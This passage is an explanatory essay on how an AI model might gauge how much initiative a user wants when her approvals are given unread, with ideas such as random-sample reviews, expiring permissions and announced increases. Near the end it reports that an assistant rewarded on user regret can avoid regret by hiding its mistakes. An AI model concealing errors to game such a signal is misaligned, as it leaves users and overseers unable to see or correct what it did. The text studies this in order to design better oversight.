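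The test counted prompts, so it doesn't show how carefully a tired person reads the final list. A single late review can also let an early mistake spoil everything after it, and Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 people preferred to confirm steps along the way for this reason. Nor can an assistant hold a reply for an evening review if somebody needs it by noon.

**Weighting approvals by evidence of reading.** If Ruth approves a long request within a second, she hasn't read it. In the opening example, the assistant could drop the 80 unread approvals and keep the 20 requests she read, of which she approved 18, giving the correct approval rate of 90%. But the method depends on good evidence of reading. If a quarter of the unread requests look as if she read them, perhaps because she left the window open, the assistant counts 38 approvals out of 40, or 95%, which is enough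 to raise the level.

People also choose which requests to check closely. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more carefully. If Ruth does the same, her quick approvals of routine requests may reflect a deliberate policy, and discarding them would lose good evidence. The assistant should therefore apply the discount separately to each kind of task, though nobody appears to have tested this.

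**Asking again at intervals.** Sharma and colleagues suggest that assistants check in with users from time to time, but they didn't test this. A general question ("Are you still happy with how I handle your mail?") is likely to get another quick yes. The assistant would do better to pick 20 of the month's actions at random, show them to Ruth together at a quiet moment, and ask which ones she would have wanted to see beforehand. She would read no more than she already does, and the sample wouldn't be skewed towards actions she happened to notice.

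It also covers actions the assistant didn't report, which nothing else on this list does reliably. The estimate is rough, because an assistant that gets 10% of its actions wrong would still have no errors in a sample of 20 about one month in eight. Combining several months makes it more reliable.

**Letting old approvals expire.** Expiry counters the ratchet because the level of initiative falls unless Ruth renews it. But if permissions lapse after 90 days and she has granted 40, she gets about 13 renewal requests a month, which she might also approve unread. Filing permissions could last a year and payment permissions a month. Expiry doesn't change the assistant's estimate of how much initiative she wants. If she renews everything without looking, the level stays the same, so renewal should depend on the random sample rather than on a click. This method is also untested for initiative.

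Announcing each increase in initiative gives Ruth a chance to object before unreported actions pile up, though the evidence for this comes from studies of older automation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites research showing that people accept consent dialogs by habit when these look like familiar boilerplate. The announcement should therefore look different from the daily requests. The assistant should also tell her how good its evidence for the increase is, for example, "You approved 98 of 100 requests and opened 20 of them."

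An assistant could judge its initiative by whether the user later regrets what it did. The ratings that fell after people had acted are the best argument for this, and the long notification tests support it, since annoyance took months to show. A month after moving a meeting, the assistant could ask whether Ruth would have preferred to decide. But regret comes too late to help with that meeting, and Ruth won't feel any if she doesn't learn what happened. Sharma and colleagues recommend training on long-term outcomes but haven't tested it.

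Using regret as a training reward could bring back the problem that Williams and colleagues found, because an assistant can avoid regret by hiding its mistakes. Their attempts to train over longer conversations, of up to ten steps, were too unstable to show whether this happens. It would be safer to use regret only to lower the assistant's level of initiative. The evidence should come from the calendar and sent mail rather than from the assistant's own reports.
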